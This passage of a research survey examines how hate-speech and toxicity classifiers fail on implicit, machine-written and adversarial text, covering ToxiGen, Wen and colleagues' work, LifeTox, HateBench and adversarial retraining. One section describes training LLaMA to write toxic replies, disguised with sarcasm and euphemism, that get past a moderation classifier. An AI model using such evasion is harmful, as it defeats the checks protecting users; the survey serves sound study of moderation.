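| *Latent Hatred* | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both models improved on every test, so training on machine-generated text can help a classifier detect hate written by people, even when the labels are unreliable. But the gains on human writing were much smaller. HateBERT's AUC rose by 0.39 on ToxiGen and by 0.07 on *Latent Hatred*, where it still scored the harmless text as more hateful than the hateful one in a third of pairs. The ToxiGen result alone would make the problem of implicit hate look nearly solved.

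HateBERT initially scored low on ToxiGen partly because some of the test set was generated with ALICE, a method used to produce wording that would mislead HateBERT. HateBERT began at 0.44 on the ALICE part, worse than guessing, and at 0.72 on the rest. Its improvement from 0.57 to 0.96 therefore comes partly from fixing weaknesses that the researchers had searched for in HateBERT specifically. This explains only some of the gain, because RoBERTa improved almost as much even though it had not been ALICE's target.

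HateBERT's score on the ALICE part of the test is hard to believe. After training on ALICE statements alone, it reached 1.00, meaning it ranked essentially every toxic statement above every harmless one. Yet human raters all agreed on only 55% of the test statements, and the labels HateBERT learned from often contradicted the raters. A perfect score would be easier to explain if the test labels, like the training labels, came from the prompts, because the model would only have to recognise which kind of prompt had produced a statement. This is a guess, and Hartvigsen and colleagues describe the test set as human-validated.

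ALICE's text may also be easy to recognise. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a language model finds a text. Measured with GPT-2, the ALICE statements had an average perplexity of 23.5, compared with 105.3 for the top-k statements, after the researchers dropped the most extreme tenth. Beam search tends to produce predictable sentences because it keeps only the most likely versions. Training on one kind of statement also carried over imperfectly to the other, with HateBERT scoring 0.80 in both directions.

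Training on ALICE's statements was not clearly better than training on ordinary top-k statements for detecting hate written by people. HateBERT trained on ALICE's statements scored 0.66 on Sap's collection, 0.60 on *Latent Hatred* and 0.54 on DynaHate. Trained on the same number of top-k statements, it scored 0.65, 0.61 and 0.59. RoBERTa scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher with ALICE's statements. HateBERT did best when trained on both kinds together, but the combined set was twice as large, so the improvement may have come more from the extra data than from the mixture.

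Newer models classify ToxiGen more accurately than human writing, even when they haven't trained on it. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) trained NV-Embed, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns text into lists of numbers, to detect hate using only the tweets in *Latent Hatred*. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful text and the F1 for harmless text, was 0.85 on the human-rated part of ToxiGen, 0.77 on Sap's collection and 0.73 on DynaHate. Training the same model on ToxiGen itself raised its ToxiGen score only to 0.87.

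Earlier methods trained on *Latent Hatred* had scored at most 0.64 on ToxiGen, so the newer model's general knowledge of language probably accounts for much of the improvement. Whatever the reason, a good score on ToxiGen is no longer strong evidence that a current classifier handles implicit hate well in real posts.

### Relabelled and filtered versions

Because the prompt labels were imperfect, Hartvigsen and colleagues released a second set of labels with the data. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on the 8,960 statements that people had rated and used it to score the entire collection. Users can compare the two labels for each statement, but the second set is only a partial remedy because the classifier makes systematic errors of its own.

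*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, selects ToxiGen statements using both their prompts and their RoBERTa scores. It takes 20,000 hateful statements that came from hateful prompts and scored at least 0.8, and 20,000 harmless ones that came from harmless prompts and scored at most 0.2. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes hateful statements that RoBERTa scored below 0.8, which are likely to include the subtlest ones. A moderation system may therefore do better on the filtered statements than on implicit hate in general.

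Other researchers used only the statements that people had rated. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) dropped those with toxicity ratings below 4 and those on which annotators disagreed, to get examples with a clear target. This left 1,608. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah kept 6,541 statements for which all annotators had named the same target group, to test whether language models assign lower probabilities to harmful sentences than to harmless ones. Their filter doesn't require annotators to agree about toxicity, so it makes the target-group labels more reliable without necessarily improving the toxicity labels.

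Even the human ratings can lead to different labels, depending on the rule used. Cheremetiev and colleagues follow ToxiGen's published code, which counts a statement as hate if two ratings add up to more than 5.5. Both ratings probably came from crowd workers, who rated each statement once as if an AI had written it and once as if a human had, although Cheremetiev and colleagues describe them as one rating by a human and one by a model. Under this rule, 38% of the 9,900 statements they used are hate. A statement rated 3 on both questions counts as hate under this rule, but only as ambiguous under the rule for the 792 test statements. Two studies that report results "on ToxiGen" may therefore have used different statements, different labels or both.

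In June 2024, the researchers released the 27,450 individual responses behind the ratings through Microsoft's *ToxiGen* code repository, where they also warn that the data can be noisy. Others can use these responses to choose their own threshold or study disagreements that an average doesn't show.

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) merged ToxiGen with four other collections and relabelled the text. They found ToxiGen's toxicity labels "particularly noisy", which they attribute to the assumption that a toxic prompt produces toxic text. Six students labelled 11,498 examples from the merged set, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.56 for toxicity. A RoBERTa classifier trained on their labels then labelled the remaining examples, roughly 287,000, so most of ToxiGen's new labels are still machine estimates.

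That classifier agreed with the students on 79% of the test examples, 40% of which came from ToxiGen. Atil and colleagues report that accuracy was 20% higher on GPT-3's text than on human writing. If this means 20 percentage points and applies to the RoBERTa classifier, it agreed with the students on about 91% of ToxiGen's statements and 71% of the human-written posts. The new labels would then be clearly better than the original ones, which matched human judgement about three times in four.

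## Toxic replies that language models write without toxic words

ToxiGen consists of single statements about minorities. A chatbot's replies are usually longer and can belittle the user, agree with a cruel remark or excuse an injustice without mentioning a minority. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) measured how often classifiers miss such replies.

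The researchers took their queries from BAD, a collection of nearly 6,000 conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots into toxic answers. They set aside 311 of the workers' remarks for testing and asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for replies that were toxic but contained no toxic words.

One worker wrote that it was awesome that children got to help in factories during the Industrial Revolution. GPT-3.5 replied that the children had learned valuable skills and that no one had forced them to work. Perspective gave this reply a toxicity score of 3.0%.

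Three annotators, all students of English, labelled each reply toxic or non-toxic. They judged about 177 of GPT-3.5's 311 replies (56.9%) toxic. Only these replies could count as classifier misses, which avoids the main fault of ToxiGen's original labels.

### Miss rates on old and new text

Wen and colleagues tested five classifiers. Two were Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. Two more were RoBERTa models that the researchers had trained themselves, one on ToxiGen and one on BAD. The fifth was Davinci003, an OpenAI language model that they asked to judge whether a text was toxic. The table gives the miss rates:

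| Toxic texts from | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | RoBERTa (ToxiGen) | RoBERTa (BAD) | Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 14.10% | 73.20% | 14.40% | 1.90% | 6.20% |
| ToxiGen | 72.28% | 67.93% | 33.97% | 20.92% | 9.24% |
| *Latent Hatred* | 72.92% | 74.64% | 42.14% | 16.09% | 11.37% |
| BAD | 76.77% | 82.11% | 55.28% | 24.85% | 26.25% |
| GPT-3.5's replies | 96.69% | 96.69% | 75.14% | 64.09% | 58.47% |

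Davinci003 and the model trained on BAD fit the researchers' description of the classifiers' performance on the older collections as impressive, but Perspective already missed 72.28% of ToxiGen's toxic texts. OpenAI's service missed 73.20% of the tweets, even though other researchers had collected them by searching for offensive words. This is perhaps because swearing alone doesn't break the rules the service enforces.

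Perspective caught 28 in 100 of ToxiGen's toxic texts but only 3 in 100 of GPT-3.5's toxic replies. The change is more striking for Davinci003, which missed one in 11 of the ToxiGen texts but more than half of the replies.

Some of the labels are open to dispute. About a third of GPT-3.5's toxic replies offended the user, another third were discriminatory, and 22% agreed with something toxic in the query. The remaining 11% were biased or misleading opinions on sensitive topics such as politics. One example of these in the annotators' instructions is a reply in which the speaker says that Donald Trump has caused a lot of harm and division and that they wouldn't want to be associated with him. Many readers would call that an ordinary political opinion, and it doesn't easily fit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

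These doubtful cases can't explain the result, though. Even if every opinion of this kind were harmless and every classifier had rightly passed them all, Perspective would still have missed 96% of the remaining replies, and Davinci003 would have missed 53%.

A more serious gap is that the researchers don't report how often each classifier flagged non-toxic replies, although they had about 134 replies from GPT-3.5 that annotators had judged non-toxic. Davinci003 may have missed fewer toxic replies than the others partly because it flagged more replies overall, whether toxic or not.

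### A model trained to avoid detection

Wen and colleagues then trained LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, using a reward for implicit toxicity and a penalty based on the toxicity score from one classifier, the RoBERTa model trained on BAD. The "before" column describes a version that had only learned from GPT-3.5's replies:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people judged toxic | 54.02% | 58.84% |
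| Missed by RoBERTa (BAD), the classifier in the penalty | 64.29% | 90.16% |
| Missed by RoBERTa (ToxiGen) | 69.05% | 82.51% |
| Missed by OpenAI Moderation | 94.64% | 97.81% |
| Missed by Perspective | 97.03% | 99.55% |
| Missed by Davinci003 | 58.34% | 62.85% |

The paper's abstract gives 90.04%, but its results table gives 90.16%. The table's figure is probably right, because the same classifier caught 9.84% in a later experiment, and the two add up to 100%.

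The four classifiers not used in the penalty also missed a larger share of toxic replies after training, and the researchers conclude that the effect carries over to classifiers that played no part in training. The evidence is good for only one of the four. The classifier trained on ToxiGen shows the largest rise, but it is built on the same RoBERTa model as the classifier in the penalty. For Davinci003, the percentages work out to 98 misses among 168 toxic replies before training and 115 among 183 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. Perspective already missed nearly all the toxic replies before training, so its miss rate could hardly rise.

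Lowering the threshold a little would not have helped much. On average, each classifier's estimate that these toxic replies were toxic was below 0.2.

The researchers read answers to 50 queries from two versions of the trained model to see which rhetorical devices disguised the meaning of toxic replies. The 1.3-billion-parameter version used an average of 0.89 devices per toxic reply, and 65% of these devices were sarcasm. The 13-billion-parameter version used 1.40 per reply, of which 35% were sarcasm, 27% roundabout phrasing, 19% euphemism and 13% contrasts between opposed ideas. Miss rates also rose with model size. A classifier that could spot sarcasm would have a clue to most of the smaller model's toxic replies, but it would need to recognize several other devices to detect the larger model's.

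The reward was unreliable. Wen and colleagues built it from replies labelled by GPT-3.5, to save the cost of human annotators. In an early test, GPT-3.5 recognised only 68.8% of the implicitly toxic replies it had written. The researchers read through its labels and found that nearly 30% of the replies it had labelled non-toxic were implicitly toxic.

### What happened when only the penalty remained

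The researchers also trained versions of the model without the reward or without the penalty. Without the reward, training pushed the model only to lower one classifier's toxicity score, much as a developer might train a chatbot to be less toxic.

Toxic replies fell from 54.02% to 20.90%, but the average miss rate of the five classifiers rose from 76.67% to 86.34%. Multiplying the share of toxic replies by the share of them that the classifiers caught shows how much toxicity they detected:

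before: 54.02% × (1 − 0.7667) = 12.6% of all replies

after: 20.90% × (1 − 0.8634) = 2.9% of all replies

The toxicity that the classifiers detected fell by 77%, while the toxicity that people found fell by 61%, so anyone relying on the classifiers would have overestimated the improvement. The toxic replies that the classifiers missed also fell, from 41.4% of all replies to 18.0%.

The same calculation for the other versions gives a worse case:

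| Training | Toxic replies | Average miss rate | Toxic replies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward or penalty | 54.02% | 76.67% | 12.6% |
| Reward only | 54.61% | 81.75% | 10.0% |
| Reward and penalty | 58.84% | 86.58% | 7.9% |
| Penalty only | 20.90% | 86.34% | 2.9% |

With both the reward and the penalty, detected toxicity fell by 37% while the replies became slightly more toxic. Anyone relying on the classifiers would have wrongly concluded that the replies had improved. However, Wen and colleagues were aiming for that outcome, so their result doesn't show that it would happen by accident.

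The penalty-only version is better evidence about accidents, but the numbers are rough. The miss rates are averages over five classifiers, only one of which was used in the penalty. The researchers don't give that classifier's own miss rate here, so the gap between its scores and human judgement may have been wider than the averages suggest. The 20.90% also amounts to only 65 toxic replies, of which the average classifier caught about nine.

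### Retraining on 4,000 replies

Wen and colleagues tried to repair the weakness by collecting 4,000 toxic replies, labelled by people. GPT-3.5 had written half of them and the trained LLaMA model the other half. They added these to the BAD data and trained a new RoBERTa classifier. The table gives the share of toxic texts that each version caught:

| Classifier's training data | BAD | GPT-3.5's replies | Trained model's replies |
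|---|---|---|---|
| BAD alone | 75.15% | 35.91% | 9.84% |
| BAD and GPT-3.5's replies | 76.31% | 80.11% | 71.58% |
| BAD and both sets of replies | 78.16% | 82.32% | 78.69% |

On the trained model's replies, the share that the classifier caught rose from 9.84% to 78.69%, and its performance on BAD did not drop. So a classifier with only 125 million parameters can learn to recognise most of this kind of toxicity from a few thousand examples.

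This result doesn't show that the classifier would work on replies from a new generator. The middle row comes closest to testing that, because the classifier there caught 71.58% of the trained model's replies without having been trained on any of them. But the model had learned to write implicitly toxic replies from GPT-3.5's examples, and it was answering remarks from the same collection, so its replies shared many patterns with the GPT-3.5 replies used to train the classifier.

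The trained model had also learned to get past the old classifier, not the repaired one. The old classifier caught about 36% of the model's toxic replies before the model trained against it, and under 10% afterwards. Nobody then trained a model against the repaired classifier, though that was the obvious next test.

The classifier that caught 78.69% of the toxic texts may also have produced more false positives. All 4,000 added replies were toxic, so it could have learned to associate GPT-3.5's polished, slightly preachy style with toxicity. Running it on the harmless replies that GPT-3.5 had written for the same test could have shown whether this happened, but the researchers report only the share of toxic texts caught.

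Datasets like this one also stay in use longer than the models that produced them. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), for example, uses the 2023 replies to study how newer language models explain their judgements of toxicity.

### Harmful advice in polite words

Some replies are harmful without insulting anyone. *LifeTox* (2023) collects 87,510 question-and-answer pairs, all written by people, from two Reddit forums, one for ethical advice and one for unethical advice. Each answer is labeled by the forum it came from, which gives 66,260 safe answers and 21,250 unsafe ones. The researchers checked a sample by hand and judged the forums' rules reliable enough to label answers this way.

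One of the unsafe answers is for a tenant who wants to stop a landlord from walking in unannounced. It suggests putting a fragile antique behind the door, letting her break it, and then claiming that it held a relative's ashes. The two forums differ little in profanity, which appears in 10.3% of safe texts and 13.9% of unsafe ones.

Perspective's F1 for unsafe advice was 0.09, so it probably caught about one unsafe answer in 20. On BeaverTails, a collection of machine-written answers to hostile questions, its F1 for unsafe answers was 0.08, and OpenAI's service scored 0.07. Perspective scored low partly because Jigsaw designed it to recognise text that offends readers, and unsafe advice may well please them.

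A RoBERTa model trained on ToxiGen made the opposite error on BeaverTails. Its F1 was 0.67 for unsafe answers but only 0.08 for safe ones, so it must have labeled nearly all answers unsafe. A similar model had missed three-quarters of GPT-3.5's toxic replies in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Training on ToxiGen evidently doesn't prepare a classifier for conversations, and whether it flags too much or too little depends on the conversations.

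A RoBERTa model trained on *LifeTox* reached a macro F1 of 0.97 on the dataset's own test set, but averaged 0.63 on three tests of machine-written answers. The 0.97 score may partly reflect differences unrelated to safety between the dataset's source forums. For example, unsafe questions averaged 98 words and safe ones 62.

GPT-3.5 reached 0.74 on the same test set without special training. It often misclassified answers that are harmless by themselves. For example, advice to save a web page as a PDF is ordinary, but not when it answers a question about how to download everything from a site before a membership ends. A classifier could not detect the problem from the answer's wording alone.

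### Newer classifiers and the degree of implicitness

*ImpScore* (2024) introduces a learned measure of how implicit a sentence is. On ToxiGen, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's moderation service all caught less of the toxic text as implicitness rose, and very little at the highest levels.

If the test used ToxiGen's original labels, some of this decline may come from mislabeled sentences. A harmless sentence labeled "toxic" contains no open abuse, so it could count as an extremely implicit attack that every classifier misses. The pattern was also less regular on a third collection, where GPT-4-Turbo and Llama improved again on the most implicit sentences.

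Models built specifically for moderation have similar trouble. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* that ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard often classified hate expressed through metaphor as harmless. *ShieldVLM* (2025) tested moderation services and models on messages that combine text with pictures, and these also generally did worse on implicit toxicity than on explicit toxicity.

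### The same model can be easy to catch

Machine-written hate isn't always hard to detect. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, with their safeguards working and with them disabled. Three of the researchers labelled the 11,016 results and discarded 3,178 refusals and similar non-answers, leaving 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones. Agreement between the labellers was much higher (alpha 0.846) than for any of the collections of implicit hate.

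Perspective's macro F1 was 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts but only 0.621 on GPT-4's. The whole decline came from false positives. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Given the number of texts of each kind, these figures imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and 98% of GPT-4's, so the lower score doesn't indicate that the newer model wrote subtler hate.

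Shen and colleagues found that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 tended to use profanity for emphasis, even in texts that praised a group.

Perspective caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hate in Shen and colleagues' test, but only about 3% of the toxic replies that Wen and colleagues obtained from the same family of models. The two groups used different definitions, but the main difference is probably what they asked the models to write. Shen and colleagues requested plain positive or negative statements, which left the model free to be openly abusive, while Wen and colleagues asked it to avoid toxic words. A miss rate for "machine-generated toxicity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers asked for.

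### Labels that come from other models

Human labels are expensive, so the largest recent collections use models to label texts. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers, which produced 791,283 texts about the same 34 groups. Six models and moderation tools then labeled each text. A text counted as hate if at least four of the six labeled it as hate, and 13.9% of the texts met this threshold.

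The four-vote rule suits open hate better than implicit hate. If three of the six judges miss a veiled insult, the text is labeled "harmless", and a classifier trained on it learns to miss the insult too. The researchers chose the rule by testing it on HateXplain, whose hateful posts are mostly explicit. Four of the judges were also among the eight models that wrote the texts, and GPT-3.5's record with its own replies is a reason for caution about this overlap.

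Zhang and colleagues had three people check 400 of the machine labels. The majority agreed with the machine label 87.0% of the time. The match was 98.2% for the 281 texts on which all three people agreed, but only about 61%, not far above chance, for the 119 on which they were divided. Many of those 119 texts are probably implicit hate.

They also tested current systems on the texts of Shen and colleagues and on a human-written collection called Measuring Hate Speech. The table gives F1 for hate. DeBERTa is a small classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on a balanced selection of 67,452 of their own texts:

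| System | Texts by language models | Social media posts by people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.890 | 0.658 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.855 | 0.562 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.843 | 0.578 |
| DeBERTa | 0.889 | 0.709 |

All four did much better on the machine-written texts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because raters graded the social media posts by severity and the researchers had to convert those grades into yes-or-no labels. After further training on the new texts, four existing classifiers improved mostly on machine-written text. One of them, built on RoBERTa, rose from 0.794 to 0.878 on the language models' texts but fell from 0.724 to 0.692 on HateXplain. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, improved about equally on machine and human writing, from 0.783 to 0.858 on the language models' texts and from 0.608 to 0.680 on the social media posts.

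Performance still varied by group. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 0.928 for texts about Christians and 0.635 for texts about straight people, a group that ToxiGen leaves out.

*ToxiREX* (2026) instead uses real Reddit comments. GPT-4o labelled the training set, and people labelled the test set. A smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels kept much of GPT-4o's performance at a fraction of the cost. Because the test labels come from people, any mistakes the smaller model copied from GPT-4o lower its score.

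Model judges are harder to trust when the toxicity is in coded language. In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made 11,150 prompts by putting dog whistles from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary into 50 sentence templates. They sent these to ten language models and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge the replies. The dog-whistle prompts led to harmful replies about four times as often as 5,900 prompts that used openly offensive words in the same templates, and nearly all of the harm was implicit.

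The fourfold difference is hard to interpret because the judge applied different rules to the two sets. It counted a reply to a coded prompt as harmful if the reply was harmful given the term's hidden meaning. For the openly offensive prompts, it counted only explicitly harmful replies, so a veiled insult would not have counted.

The first rule also counts some misunderstandings as endorsements. A model that misses the hidden meaning may reply favorably to what looks like an ordinary phrase, and the judge can mark the reply as harmful. Liu and colleagues checked 500 of the judge's scores, and people agreed with 92.6% of them. This agreement shows that the judge applied the rules much as people would, but it doesn't separate replies that endorse the prejudice from replies that miss the hidden meaning.

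## Retrained classifiers and language-model judges

Most of the repairs so far, such as spelling correction for disguised words or ToxiGen for implicit hate, address one kind of failure each. For a more general repair, developers can keep asking people to fool the classifier and retrain it on the texts that succeed, or they can replace it with a language model that judges each text against a written policy.

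### Attack, label, retrain, repeat

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Crowd workers tried to get messages past it that they considered offensive, meaning not OK to send in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and saw the classifier's result after every try. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them and invited new attacks. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

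After three rounds, the researchers changed the task. Workers now saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply to it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 2.89 |
| Messages that got past the classifiers | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Offensive messages containing profanity | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

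The classifier became harder to fool with each of the first three rounds, and workers had to avoid obvious abuse. When other workers wrote offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. In samples of 100 messages, the first-round attacks used more negation than these messages (23% against 12%), used more figurative language (19% against 11%), and more often depended on knowledge of the world (14% against 8%).

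The attacks became easier again when the sentences were replies in a conversation, because a sentence that is harmless alone can be cruel as a reply. The researchers give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" It's unclear how much easier the attacks became. With two tries per point, a success rate of 76.8% should give about 4.7 points, not 2.89, so one of those figures is probably wrong or measures something different. The two measures are consistent in the other three rounds.

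### More false positives on ordinary comments

Dinan and colleagues measured the retrained classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of flagged texts that really are offensive. Recall, R, is the share of offensive texts that the classifier flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. Then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

which is low if either share is low.

On test messages from all three rounds, the classifier trained on attacks reached an F1 of 0.676. One trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages reached only 0.418, so the improvement came from the type of training data rather than the amount. In the conversation task, the best model reached 0.664 when given the earlier messages and 0.590 when given only the reply.

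The attackers did not write the Wikipedia comments, and there the retrained classifier did worse than the original. The last two columns of the table convert the published precision and recall into numbers of comments, for a sample with 1,000 offensive comments in it:

| Added training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Offensive comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
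| None | 0.853 | 0.815 | 0.834 | 815 | 141 |
| 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.821 | 820 | 178 |
| 3,000 attacks | 0.714 | 0.861 | 0.780 | 861 | 346 |

After three rounds of attacks, the classifier caught fewer than 50 more offensive comments but wrongly flagged about 200 more harmless ones. Its cut-off may partly explain this. The researchers adjusted it to suit the attack data, in which offensive messages look mild, and a cut-off low enough to catch those also catches many harmless complaints. A moderator could raise it again but would then miss more of the subtle abuse.

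The attack data also left out harmless messages that the classifier flagged, because workers earned points only for offensive messages that it passed. The harmless training examples came from friendly small talk between strangers, so they included little heated but acceptable argument for a classifier to learn from.

### Attacks in both directions

For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained 20 annotators and paid them £16 an hour over four months to write hateful text that a RoBERTa classifier would miss and harmless text that it would flag. The classifier was first trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing collections. The annotators added 41,255 entries in four rounds, 54% of them hateful.

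In the first round, they attacked however they liked. In the second, they worked from a list of known weaknesses, and in the last two they took ideas from real hateful posts. From the second round on, half of the entries were small rewrites of other entries that reversed the correct label. "Muslims are not a threat to the UK" is one example. The table shows how often the current classifier was wrong:

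| Round | All entries | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged | Implicit hate missed | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% | – | – |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 53.8% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% | 44.5% | 18.3% |

(The paper's prose swaps the rates for hateful and harmless entries, but only the order in its table produces the stated totals.)

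After round two, the classifier improved only by producing fewer false positives. It missed a slightly higher share of hateful entries in round four than in round two, partly because annotators wrote more implicit hate, which the paper calls "animosity". Animosity grew from 15% of hateful entries in round two to 29% in round four, and the classifier still missed 44.5% of it. The annotators had also become more skilled, so the classifier could have improved even if its error rate stayed the same. Some of the late errors are open to dispute, since agreement about the entries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.815 in round two to 0.52 in round four.

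Scoring every classifier on the same test set gives a better idea of progress. On the round-four test set, the original classifier had a macro F1 of 0.609. Adding the first round's entries to the training data left the score at 0.609, adding the second round's raised it to 0.748, and adding the third round's raised it to 0.760. A model trained on the second round alone scored 0.749 with a small fraction of the data.

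So the kind of example seems to matter more than the number. Round two introduced both the list of weaknesses and the matched rewrites, and the experiment can't separate their effects. But the rewrites are a likely cause, because when two sentences have opposite labels and differ by only a word, the classifier has little to learn from except that word. The round-one entries were 65% hateful and included no such pairs.

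Vidgen and colleagues also ran their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of short matched sentences that test negation, slurs and other known difficulties. Accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the one attacked in round four, compared with 77% for Perspective, the best of the four systems in the HateCheck study. After the first round of retraining, the classifier got 91% of the hateful sentences right but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before. The round-four classifier got 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones right.

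That is the best evidence that retraining can reduce misses and false positives together, but the test wasn't fully independent. The list of weaknesses that annotators used in round two overlaps heavily with HateCheck, and Vidgen worked on both projects. Both tests also consist of sentences that people wrote to test classifiers, so neither measures how many false positives a newspaper would get in a day.

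*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to emoji, which can replace the name of a group or serve as the insult. Its 3,930 test statements exposed weaknesses in existing models. Training on 5,912 adversarial examples made models substantially better at detecting hate expressed with emoji, and they remained good at detecting it in plain text. However, a team can retrain a classifier this way only after someone has noticed the new disguise.

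### Looking inside a classifier that fails

Developers can retrain a classifier without knowing why it failed. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried to find the parts of a classifier responsible for its failures. They trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw's comments and on ToxiGen. Each model has 144 attention heads, small components that combine information from different words in a text.

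The attack used each model's internal workings to find word substitutions that changed its classification. In a toxic comment that began "Your observations are consistent with", replacing "observations" with "terms" made a model classify the comment as non-toxic, even though the insult at the end remained. The researchers then switched off each head in turn by replacing its output with zeros, and checked whether the model did better on the altered texts.

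In the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw's comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on altered comments from almost zero to 70.6%. Accuracy started so low because the test contained only the attacks that had succeeded, about a third of the 7,400 tried on this model. Switching off two heads raised accuracy further, to 73.1%, and lowered it on ordinary comments by less than 0.6 points, so the repair appears to have little downside.

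Most of the altered comments were not abuse. Only 583 of the 7,400 original comments were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the 2,415 successful attacks made a harmless comment look toxic. A program that labeled every comment harmless would get at least 76% of this test right, which is better than the repaired model.

The small cost on ordinary comments is misleading for the same reason. When a share π of the texts is toxic,

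accuracy = πR + (1−π)S,

where R is recall and S is the share of harmless texts that the classifier passes. With the two heads off, accuracy fell by 1.67 points on a test with 10% toxic texts and by 36.88 points on one with 90%. Those two figures together imply that R fell by about 41 points while S rose by about 3. The repaired model raised fewer false alarms because it had stopped recognising a great deal of abuse. Furniturewala and Zubiaga themselves conclude that the heads act as detectors of toxic text, but they still recommend switching them off for models like this one.

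Their results on ToxiGen are more useful, because about half of those texts carried a toxic label. Here is the accuracy on altered statements after each repair:

| Repair | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off two heads | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| Training with small shifts in the models' word representations | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Adding altered statements to the training data | 45.3% | 58.9% |

The repairs changed accuracy on unaltered statements by less than a point. Ordinary retraining on altered text worked best, but the retrained models still misclassified 41% to 55% of the altered statements. The researchers appear to have tested the repaired models on attacks designed for the unrepaired ones, as Wen and colleagues did with their retrained classifier, so attacks designed for the repaired models would probably cause more errors.

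### Models that read a policy

A fixed classifier gets its definition of toxicity from the labels in its training data. If a newspaper decides that polite calls to take away a group's vote should count as toxic, the developers have to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A policy-reading model gets the definition from a policy in its prompt, along with the text and possibly the conversation around it, so a moderator can change the rule by editing a sentence of the policy. The model then writes a verdict, which for Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, is "safe" or "unsafe".

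This makes the policy itself a source of errors. Llama Guard 2's list of harms doesn't cover plain rudeness, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that it flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic comments from Jigsaw. The model was following its policy, but a publisher who replaced Perspective with it without changing the policy would miss nearly everything Perspective was built to find.

Hartmann and colleagues consider being able to supply a definition an improvement over fixed classifiers. They also point out that whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Two studies can both report the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as unsafe while using different definitions of "unsafe".

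A written policy against coded language also depends on the model recognising the code, unless the policy lists every term and someone keeps the list current.

### How well language models apply definitions of hate

In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) gave four general language models a post, a set of labels and the definition of each label, much as a moderator works from a written policy. In HateXplain, the models chose between hateful, offensive and normal. In *Latent Hatred*, they chose between implicit hate, explicit hate and no hate. The third and hardest task was to sort the implicit hate from *Latent Hatred* into its six types, such as grievance, irony and inferiority.

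The researchers ran each task with definitions alone and again with 16 labelled examples per class in the prompt. They repeated the runs with examples three times, using different random selections. The table gives macro F1, here the plain average of the F1 for every class, first without examples and then with them. ModernBERT is a conventional classifier, which they trained on all the available training data for each task:

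| Model | HateXplain | Implicit, explicit or no hate | Six types of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.25 | 0.42 / 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.38 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.48 |
| ModernBERT | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

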